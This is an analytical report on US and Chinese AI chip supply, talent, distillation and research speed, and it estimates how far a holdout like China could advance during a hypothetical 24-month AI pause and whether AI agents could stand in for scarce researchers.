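Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the newest national shares, based on customs and production records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers who owns the chips, and *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an older Epoch AI estimate.

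| Estimate | United States | China | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Where AI computing power has ended up since 2022 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% | Ownership at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips |
| Older estimate cited by Tao | About 70% | About 15% | National shares |

Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between 5% and 10%. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the 5% owned by Chinese companies is about 1 million. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought another 660,000 into China through 2025, though the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding 660,000 raises China's share to about 8%. The older figure of 15% is probably out of date, because China's share has been falling.

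Chinese figures give a similar total. According to Tao, a Chinese industry conference put national AI capacity at 788 exaflops in mid-2025, and the research firm IDC expected 1,037 by the end of the year. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, and an H100 performs about a thousandth of that, so IDC's number also comes to about 1 million H100-equivalents. These figures may still leave out some capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because little information is public.

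None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know how many there are, and that US rules set no limit on how much a Chinese customer could rent remotely. But Washington has reportedly begun to restrict such rentals. During a pause, the participating governments could order cloud companies to stop renting to Chinese customers. If they didn't, renting might get cheaper, because American laboratories would have idle training chips.

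China could also buy more foreign chips than it does. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in late 2025, but Beijing reportedly urged some companies to hold off and use Chinese chips (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026). Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee that Chinese-made chips took 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, and that Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. Part of the shortage is therefore Beijing's choice, though Washington might stop allowing H200 sales once a pause began. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

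Rated speed also makes China's chips look more useful for training than they are. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is about five times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT by rated speed but eight to ten times as fast in training, because the Huawei chips lose more time to communication delays and failures. Dozens of developers share China's chip supply (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*), so no single laboratory has close to the national total. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

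Large American technology companies also outspend their Chinese counterparts on capital investment by about seven to one. The investment firm Capital Group expects the American companies' capital spending to rise from $425 billion in 2025 to $791 billion in 2026, and the Chinese companies' from $57 billion to $118 billion, according to Lee's Bamboo Works article, *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. The ratio would fall from 7.5 to 6.7. Goldman Sachs' estimate for 2026 implies a ratio of between five and seven.

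These ratios are only a rough guide to computing power for AI research, because capital spending also covers buildings and ordinary cloud services, and export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy with the money. Lee also cites a 23-to-1 gap in private AI investment, but that gap is less relevant to buying chips, since companies such as Alibaba pay for data centres out of their own profits. Alibaba's finances are under strain, with capital spending up 75% and net profit down 75% in the quarter to June. It then sold $10.2 billion of new shares.

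The Chinese government could narrow the spending gap. It was reportedly considering a plan to invest about 2 trillion yuan in AI data centres over five years, or roughly $59 billion a year. If that were added to the companies' $118 billion, the ratio would fall to about 4.5.

### How much is left for experiments

Serving users competes with research for the same chips. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and needs 60,000 to serve its users, leaving 40,000 for research. If usage grows by half, serving users takes 90,000 chips and research gets 10,000, a quarter of what it had.

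A company can avoid that squeeze if its supply of chips grows fast enough. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. About half of the 2025 total went to research and training. That half, about 850,000, was more than twice OpenAI's entire capacity in 2024, so the company could serve many more people and still do much more research. It was also nearly as much as Chinese companies legally owned in total.

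Chinese laboratories can ease the shortage by using Chinese chips to serve users. Answering a question depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on memory speed than on calculation speed. DeepSeek reportedly has about 16,000 Huawei chips. Ryan Cunningham estimates that they could handle all its current traffic and much of its post-training, the stage after pre-training in which a laboratory refines a model. DeepSeek could then keep its Nvidia chips for pre-training and experiments. ByteDance and Tencent had announced similar plans by 2025, according to Blablová and Rahman.

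Chinese companies seem able to complete a large final training run. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Nobody outside the company has verified this, but Cunningham finds it technically plausible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days. The model performs well below the frontier.

Cunningham thinks the final training run may use a fifth or less of the computing power that goes into developing a model, with the rest going to smaller trial versions, tests of data and post-training. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says the company has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. If these were all H100s running at 30% efficiency, a final run as large as Cunningham estimates for Kimi K3 would take about seven weeks. The whole development programme would take about eight months, even if DeepSeek used none of the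 chips to serve customers. OpenAI's 850,000 H100-equivalents could do the computing for the whole programme in less than a week.

Unlike the final training run, experiments don't all need the same kind of chip. Engineers can't easily join chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other makers into one large training cluster, but they can give each maker's chips a separate, smaller job. Cambricon shipped about 142,000 chips in 2025. Some of China's experiment compute therefore takes extra work from its engineers and researchers to use, because each maker has its own software and Chinese chip software has a reputation for bugs and poor documentation.

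### What laboratory heads said in January 2026

Three heads of Chinese AI teams spoke about the race with the United States at a meeting in Beijing on 10 January 2026. They agreed that American laboratories had more computing power, but differed on how much this mattered.

Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba's Qwen, said American computing infrastructure was probably 10 to 100 times larger, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. He also said daily demand took up the vast majority of his team's computing power. The lower end of his range is close to the national ratio of about seven. The rest makes sense only as a comparison between laboratories, such as OpenAI's 850,000 H100-equivalents for research against DeepSeek's 20,000, a ratio of more than 40.

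Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more optimistic and thought it highly likely that a Chinese firm would be the world's leading AI company within three to five years. He said China was ahead in electricity and infrastructure, and that its main bottlenecks were chip production, including the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, and the software for using the chips. But he thought Chinese researchers were better at improving existing methods than at inventing new ones, and still lacked "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm".

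Tang Jie, who co-founded Zhipu, warned that the gap with American companies might be widening because they kept many models unreleased. He was more hopeful about younger Chinese researchers, who he thought were willing to take risks and would do more original work if they had more time and less pressure to deliver products.

eWeek reports that the speakers put a Chinese company's chances of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at under 20%, and that one called even this "highly optimistic". That can't have been everybody's estimate, since Yao expected the opposite.

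All three companies had reasons to complain about chips. Alibaba and Tencent buy many of them and would gain from looser export rules or more state help, and a chip shortage is a convenient excuse for a model that trails. Tang's warning is harder to explain by self-interest, because Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong that week and a widening gap was bad news for its new investors.

The complaint that Chinese laboratories take too few risks is separate from the number of researchers they have, but the chip shortage may partly explain their caution. A team that has enough chips for only a few large experiments a year will tend to choose ones that seem likely to work. A habit of following others may also limit originality.

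### DeepSeek on chips and hiring

Liang was even clearer than Lin that computing power was the main problem. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he told investors in 2026, according to minutes quoted in Zhang's Yicai article, *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Swissinfo's *Fundador de DeepSeek señala al acceso a computación como la mayor brecha* reports that he attributed the differences in talent, models and applications to the difference in computing power. DeepSeek put itself 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and said it had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power.

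The minutes seem to be genuine, but they are not an official record. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round within days of the remarks going viral. Liang was speaking in private, so he was probably not lobbying governments. But he was trying to raise money, and investors' money might fix a shortage of chips. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reported that DeepSeek planned to build its own large computing clusters.

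Liang also backed the claim with his own money, contributing 40% of DeepSeek's first outside funding round of 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. He has shown little interest in winning more consumers, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* recounts that the company considered closing its consumer products at one point in 2025. That fits a laboratory that puts research ahead of users, but ChinaTalk attributes the idea of closing the products to how little effort DeepSeek put into them, not to a lack of chips.

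Liang's emphasis was different in a 2024 interview, when he said that Chinese innovation lacked confidence and knowledge of how to organise talented people, not capital, according to the encyclopedia article *Liang Wenfeng*. He added that DeepSeek had not hired anybody particularly special. The two views are compatible if DeepSeek had solved its organisational problem by 2026 and then run short of chips.

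DeepSeek also seems to consider some of its people hard to replace. Its firmest condition for investors was that they must not poach its staff, according to *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026), an insider account that is difficult to check. The condition would make sense, since Tencent, one of the investors, had already hired a DeepSeek researcher. Liang can think that China has plenty of good researchers and still worry about losing the few dozen who know how DeepSeek trains its models.

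### A survey that found talent scarcer

The best-known evidence that talent matters more than computing power comes from a US survey that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University ran mainly in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. CSET published the results in 2023, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) presented them at an AI conference. The two publications are not independent evidence because they use the same survey, as the materials in CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* confirm.

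Gelles and colleagues collected the addresses of 27,172 authors at American institutions and 3,894 people in American industry. They received 410 complete and 123 partial replies. They don't give a response rate, but it was about 1.7% if every address received an invitation. Of those who completed the survey, 67% worked in universities and 29% in companies.

| Question | Talent | Compute |
|---|---|---|
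| Very or extremely important to their most significant project | 90% | 52% |
| First spending priority if their project's budget doubled | 52% | About 20% |

The second question comes closer to identifying the binding constraint, because people wouldn't spend extra money on an input they already had plenty of, even an essential one. But the respondents could buy chips freely, which Chinese laboratories can't, so their answers may not apply to those laboratories.

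Computing power still mattered to these researchers. In the previous two years, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project for lack of it, but 43% had never rejected one for that reason. In AIhub's interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), two of the researchers who ran the survey suggested that university researchers with few chips no longer felt the shortage because they had already chosen subjects that didn't need many.

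Heavy users were the exception, as they worried more about getting enough computing power and were more likely to spend extra money on it. Gelles and colleagues' heaviest group included everyone whose largest project had used more than 50,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). DeepSeek's 20,000 chips could do that much work in two and a half hours. Ryan Cunningham estimates that LongCat's final run alone took about 41 million chip-hours, roughly 800 times the threshold, although the chips differ.

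The exception therefore describes a frontier laboratory much better than the main result does. This is an extrapolation, because few respondents worked at that scale, and Gelles and colleagues warn against strong conclusions about the heaviest users. But they accept that computing power constrained progress towards more general models. Micah Musser, who led the 2023 report, argued in The Hill that policymakers should attend to the whole field and not only "a few important but anomalous language models", but those are the models a pause would cover.

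Researchers who think talent matters most have an interest in the answer, much as laboratory heads do when they ask for chips. Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race* notes that CSET itself cautioned that researchers might overrate their own importance.

### What companies pay for

Chip smuggling is better evidence of a chip shortage than companies' complaints are. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Smugglers would not take legal risks on that scale unless buyers badly needed the chips.

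Chinese laboratories also spend much of their researchers' time saving computing power. They build models that use only a small part of the network for each word, store numbers less precisely and redesign how models process earlier parts of a long text. American companies use these methods too, but Chan thinks they are much more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity. Meituan's engineers divided LongCat's training among their chips in six ways to make up for weak hardware. A laboratory with plenty of chips but too few skilled people would be more likely to waste some computing power to save its engineers' time.

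Pay suggests a shortage of people, but only at the very top. Some interns in China earn 5,000 yuan (about $700) a day and some annual packages exceed 100 million yuan (about $14 million), according to the headline of a feature by 智能涌现. Even so, star researchers cost little compared with data centres. If 120 to 240 people each earn at least 10 million yuan a year, their combined pay is at least $170 million to $340 million. Five times the higher figure would still be less than 2% of the $118 billion that Capital Group expects large Chinese technology companies to invest in 2026. The comparison is rough because much of that investment serves ordinary customers.

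American companies have allegedly offered individual researchers up to $100 million, according to ARI's *The Weakest Link*, a policy paper from an American advocacy group. A good researcher is worth more to a company with more chips, so these offers don't necessarily show that talent is scarcer in the United States. Somebody who makes a $10 billion cluster 1% more productive adds about $100 million of value, while the same improvement on a $1 billion cluster adds $10 million. Lower top salaries in China are therefore to be expected if its laboratories have good researchers but too few chips for them to use.

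Job vacancies are much weaker evidence. A national count of unfilled AI jobs would mix openings for the few people who can design a training run with openings for the many who build applications, maintain data centres or label data. It would also miss most of the relevant hiring, since companies usually approach senior researchers directly or through headhunters. A low number of research vacancies could mean either that a laboratory had found everybody it wanted or that it had no chips for new people to use.

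DeepSeek has been advertising for people to work on AI agent products and wanted applicants who knew tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, according to LabIndex's unsigned summary, *DeepSeek Before V4*. The advertisements suggest that the company needed product engineers, but a shortage of them would do little to slow its research.

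## What changes when the follower has to lead

Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips, partly because American laboratories went first. During a pause they could keep using what the Americans had already worked out, but once they passed the paused frontier they would have to find the next improvements themselves.

### What following saves

The easiest thing for a follower to learn from a leader is that something can be done. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and published little about how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek still had to find a working method, but it knew that one existed, so it could commit people and chips to the project without worrying that the approach was a dead end.

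Papers and open code save detailed work, because a researcher who has a method and its settings can skip most of the tests its inventors ran. Distillation replaces some of the computing power and paid labour used to make training material. People hired from the leader, including returnees, know which experiments failed, and companies rarely publish that.

| What the follower gets | What it mainly saves | After a pause begins |
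|---|---|---|
| Proof that something is possible | Researchers' time and compute spent on dead ends | No new proofs, and the old ones run out at the paused frontier |
| Papers and open code | Researchers' time and repeated tests | Old work stays available, and universities keep publishing |
| Distillation | Training compute and the cost of making data | Continues while access lasts, but the teachers stop improving |
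| Hired know-how | Failed experiments | May increase at first, then goes out of date |

New university papers would help a holdout less than one might expect from their number. Few universities have the chips to show that a method works in a very large model, and the companies that do have them publish little. A holdout would therefore keep getting ideas from abroad but would have to pay for the expensive large-scale tests itself.

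### Distillation and the dispute over it

According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, distillation once meant training a student model to match the probabilities its teacher assigned to each possible next word. The looser kind used today needs only questions and answers, so a developer can distil a model without access to its internals.

Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. That was close to a best case, since its developers had full access to a small teacher. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes a more typical Chinese example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University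 selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and ended up with 10,750 examples for further training of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

American companies and the US government accuse several Chinese laboratories of distilling American models covertly, on an industrial scale and against the companies' terms of use. Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three laboratories had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later reported further campaigns by seven laboratories, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. In September, three US security agencies said in a joint advisory that distillation had made Chinese development significantly faster and cheaper, ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports.

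China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technology, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). In July it had also claimed that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. In at least one reported case, the American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce some of its early training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic agrees that distillation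 has legitimate uses, so the two sides mainly disagree about permission and scale.

The facts are hardest to establish for individual models. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable to help develop Kimi K3. Some experts doubt that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models came out so close together (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Others noted the lack of evidence and pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

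The more important question for a pause is how much Chinese laboratories would lose without distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that a stronger model's answers are very useful for starting a new model on reasoning, but that losing them would not greatly hamper Chinese laboratories. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories that lack a large technology company's data.

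Rough arithmetic supports the view that distillation matters mostly in the later stages of training. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text), they would total 160 billion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion, according to a table by Luong (2026) in *Two Loops*, a working paper for a US congressional commission. The exchanges would be less than half a percent of that. But a strong model's worked solution to a hard problem is far more useful for training than the same amount of ordinary web text, so the exchanges could still have a large effect.

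US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". Distillation alone tends to produce a model no better than the one it copies, but a laboratory can combine it with its own research. American models would stop improving during a pause, so even a modest improvement on them would put China ahead.

Pausing governments could order companies to block Chinese users, which might slow the catch-up phase. Kratsios argued in April that models built on distillation might not hold up as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A block would not remove answers Chinese laboratories had already collected or the open-weight models on their servers. Strong open-weight models already serve as teachers, and Lambert suggests in *How distillation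 is used today* that they may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them. But a holdout could not learn from any of these teachers how to pass the paused frontier.

### How fast followers catch up

"Algorithmic progress" can refer to two measurements. Catch-up progress is how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls after a model first reaches it. Frontier progress is how quickly better methods raise the highest capability any model has reached.

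The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls. For each of several levels, its author identified the models released from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute required fell 16-fold a year at the median level and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average. After considering other evidence, the author estimated a rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

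A study closer to frontier progress is Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and fitted this equation:

C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Among models that set new capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

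The last column of the table shows how long it would take, at each of these rates, before a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute could match a model the leader has today.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Range | Wait with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI Technical Governance Team, catch-up | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues, models with record capability | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 15 months |
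| Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 9-fold | 3 to 40 | 13 months |
| Epoch AI, all training compute | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 12 months |

If the central estimates were right, following would shorten the wait from 15 months to nine. The ranges overlap heavily, so the difference could be much smaller, and part of it comes from the methods. When Ho and colleagues tried an approach like MIRI's, their median rose to about 10-fold.

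The difference also doesn't measure the value of distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate, but according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, including them made little difference. A commenter on that post thought two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, had driven its result. When the author removed both, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the objection. But the commenter also pointed out that newer models are more likely to be tuned for benchmarks, and that many use extra computing power when they answer. Both would make catching up look faster than it is.

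Epoch AI adds that much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress probably comes from better data, including synthetic data from other models. A holdout could keep improving its data alone, but in the solo phase it would have to produce training material for problems that no existing model could solve reliably.

### Why leading takes more experiments

Suppose one new idea in 20 works in a full-size model, and each test occupies 1,000 chips for a week. A leader who can't tell good ideas from bad would need 20 tests on average for each success, or 20,000 chip-weeks. A follower who already knows which idea works might need three attempts to get the details right, or 3,000 chip-weeks.

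Better researchers need less compute for each success. If one in ten of the ideas they picked succeeded, each success would take 10,000 chip-weeks. Good judgement about which ideas to test therefore matters more to a leader than to a follower, and matters most where chips are scarce. But even excellent researchers need to run the tests, so if China passed the frontier, it would need both more original researchers and more compute for experiments.

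Failures are also harder for a leader to interpret. Engineers who fail to copy a known method can look for their own mistake, but when a new method fails, the idea may be wrong, the code may contain an error, or the model may be too small for the method to help. Finding out which usually takes more experiments, so a team with few chips may give up on a good idea.

Small tests only partly solve this. Josephson and his colleagues reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Epoch AI describes a study that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with a small amount of training compute, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. A laboratory that ran only the smaller test would have seen the improvement but badly underestimated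 it. This evidence is limited because the comparison used far less compute than any frontier model and Josephson's team ran only small tests.

The history of the field fits the argument. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws (rules for predicting how much a model improves with size and compute) and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. According to the article, laboratories with little compute are unlikely to out-innovate those with more, and will probably replicate their work instead. Compute may not be the only reason, because rich laboratories also attract strong researchers. The article reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs.

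### How original Chinese research is

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in 2023 that China's AI developers mostly followed American ones. Chinese laboratories have since published methods that American developers use. In 2024, for example, DeepSeek described GRPO, a method for reinforcement learning. Developers had usually trained a second model to estimate how well the first was doing. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question many times and rewards the answers that beat the group's average, so it does not need a second model. Nvidia and the American non-profit Ai2 have used GRPO.

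Luong goes further and writes that Chinese laboratories have developed advances that are now industry standards. Her main examples support a weaker claim. She acknowledges that DeepSeek's R1 did not introduce the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only part of its network for each word, but made it popular in large open models. R1 also helped spread step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI had already shown in o1. Making someone else's idea cheap and reliable takes skill, but a holdout in the solo phase would also need new ideas.

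This fits Yao Shunyu's view that Chinese researchers are better at improving existing methods than at inventing new ones. eWeek reports that he wanted China to put more resources into basic research and fewer into deployment. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

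A lack of capable people is the least convincing explanation. Roughly two in five top researchers at American institutions earned their first degree in China, so Chinese undergraduate education evidently doesn't prevent people from doing original work. But those who left may have been unusually independent, and American doctorates and colleagues probably helped them, so they are an imperfect guide to researchers who stayed in China. China may still have too few people who have led a new line of research from the first idea to a large model.

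Incentives explain more. A company can save money by letting others pay for failed experiments and waiting to see what works. Tang Jie of Zhipu also blamed the constant pressure to deliver products. During a pause, a laboratory at the paused frontier would gain nothing by waiting, and the first Chinese company to find something new could take a lead over every other developer in the world. If incentives are the main cause, Chinese research should become more original within a year or two.

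The chip shortage would remain. It has encouraged inventions such as GRPO that save computing power, but it also discourages large and uncertain experiments. A holdout might therefore continue to find more efficient ways to reach known capabilities but discover few new ones. Either the shortage or having a leader to follow could explain the record so far, since Chinese laboratories have had both throughout.

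### A 24-month pause

If the holdout starts four months behind, the shortest of the published estimates, and keeps its present speed while it catches up, it reaches the paused frontier in month 4. It then has 20 months left for the solo phase.

In the earlier example, a holdout with as many researchers as the former frontier laboratories and a tenth of their compute had 0.18 to 0.43 of their research input, depending on how easily researchers can replace compute. If speed is proportional to research input, 20 months of work in the solo phase would produce what the frontier laboratories used to achieve in about four to nine months.

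The table gives the result in months of former frontier progress for three values of s, the elasticity of substitution.

| Holdout's inputs in the solo phase | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 3.6 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Twice the compute | 6.7 | 8.9 | 10.5 |
| Twice the researchers | 3.8 | 8.9 | 15.0 |
| Twice both | 7.3 | 12.6 | 17.3 |

If researchers and chips are hard to substitute for each other, doubling the staff adds about a week of progress over 20 months, while doubling the compute adds three months. If they are easy to substitute, doubling the staff adds more than six months. The extra researchers would have to be as good as the existing ones, which would be hard to achieve with new graduates.

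The starting gap matters less than these inputs. With a seven-month gap, the solo phase would last 17 months and add about three to seven months of progress at the former pace. The holdout's compute matters more. If it had a seventh of the frontier's compute, which is roughly the ratio of China's national compute to America's, a 20-month solo phase would add five to nine and a half months of progress at that pace.

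Several of the assumptions are doubtful, and they don't all err in the same direction:

- The holdout would probably not keep its full speed until month 4 and then slow down overnight. It would have less to copy as it got closer, so it might arrive later.
- Much of the frontier laboratories' work duplicated what others were doing. If speed rises only with the square root of research input, the 20 months would add about nine to 13 months of former progress instead of four to nine.
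- The former frontier's inputs grew every year, while the calculation holds the holdout's fixed. As ideas got harder to find, a holdout with fixed inputs would slow down.
- The calculation leaves out any help that AI systems give with research.

It also covers only better methods, although frontier models improved partly because companies used more compute to train them. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, but that better methods would have added only about 0.3 if training compute had stayed the same. By that ratio, a holdout that couldn't enlarge its training runs would end the pause only about two to five months ahead, measured at the former rate of progress. This adjustment is rough, because their range for the 0.3 runs from 0.1 to 0.5.

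When the pause ended, American laboratories would become the followers. They would know what China had shown to be possible, and they could also study and distil Chinese models if Chinese companies still published the parameters. With several times as much compute as China, they could probably catch up faster than China had.

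## Whether AI systems can stand in for scarce researchers

The estimate for a 24-month pause left out AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing, running and fixing code. If agents can do research, a laboratory with too few researchers can run more agents instead. But agents need chips, so the laboratory's shortage of talent would become a shortage of computing power.

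### Buying labour with chips

In the production function for research, L stood for the number of researchers. With agents, it becomes effective labour:

L = H + q × g × T

- H is the number of human researchers.
- T is the laboratory's research compute, leaving out final training runs.
- g is the share of that compute that runs agents.
- q is the number of researchers whose work one unit of compute can do. It rises as models improve.

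The remaining compute, (1 − g) × T, goes to experiments. A chip running an agent can't test an idea at the same time, so the laboratory has to choose how to divide its compute between agents and experiments.

The simplest case is s = 1 with so few humans that H hardly matters. Research input is then proportional to g^a × (1 − g)^(1 − a), where a is the weight of labour and g is the share of compute given to agents. Moving a little compute from experiments to agents raises research input in proportion to a/g and lowers it in proportion to (1 − a)/(1 − g). The gain and loss are equal when g = a, which is the best split. If labour has a weight of one third, agents should get a third of the compute.

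Human researchers lower the best share to a − (1 − a) × H/(q × T). If that number is negative, the laboratory should run no agents. Suppose a frontier laboratory and a holdout each have 1,000 researchers, the holdout has a tenth of the frontier laboratory's compute, and a is 0.5.

| | Weak agents | Good agents | Very good agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers the frontier's compute could replace if it ran only agents | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
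| Best share for agents, frontier | 0% | 45% | 49.5% |
| Best share for agents, holdout | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| Frontier's research input, compared with having no agents | Same | 1.7 times | 5.1 times |
| Holdout's research input, compared with having no agents | Same | Same | 1.7 times |
| Holdout's research input as a share of the frontier's | 32% | 18% | 11% |

With good agents, the frontier laboratory gains the equivalent of 4,500 researchers. The holdout gains nothing, because it would lose more from giving up experiments than it would gain in labour. As agents improve further, human researchers matter less on both sides, so having many of them would be less of an advantage, and the holdout's share of research input falls towards its share of compute.

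The example probably exaggerates the trade-off for China, because it treats all chips alike. A Chinese laboratory could run agents on Huawei chips, just as it can serve customers on them, and keep its Nvidia chips for experiments.

The split also depends on s. If s is below 1, better agents should get a smaller share of the compute, because a few of them can keep the scarce experiment chips busy.

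### What the American laboratories reported in 2026

In September, Anthropic announced that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leads" is level 4 on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works with no human in the loop), and means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured.

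The 26% is a share of work, so it is a weak guide to how much faster Anthropic makes progress. If that share took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, a project would finish only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models for the ratings, so outsiders can't easily check it.

Speeding up one part of the work shifts the bottleneck to another. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Code review has since become the bottleneck because people still do it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

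OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each of their own workdays. The median researcher's use would have cost a customer more than $600 a day.

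If a day of agent time were as productive as a researcher's day, OpenAI's effective labour would have quadrupled. At s = 1 and a labour weight of one third, that would raise research input by 60%. But an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. In the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown, so agents may not be the only cause.

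A better measure would be the share of a laboratory's research budget spent on running agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking a related measure, the share spent on capital, because benchmarks may not reflect automation in real work. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending for agents, but they quote OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Without a starting figure, that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.3% to 30%.

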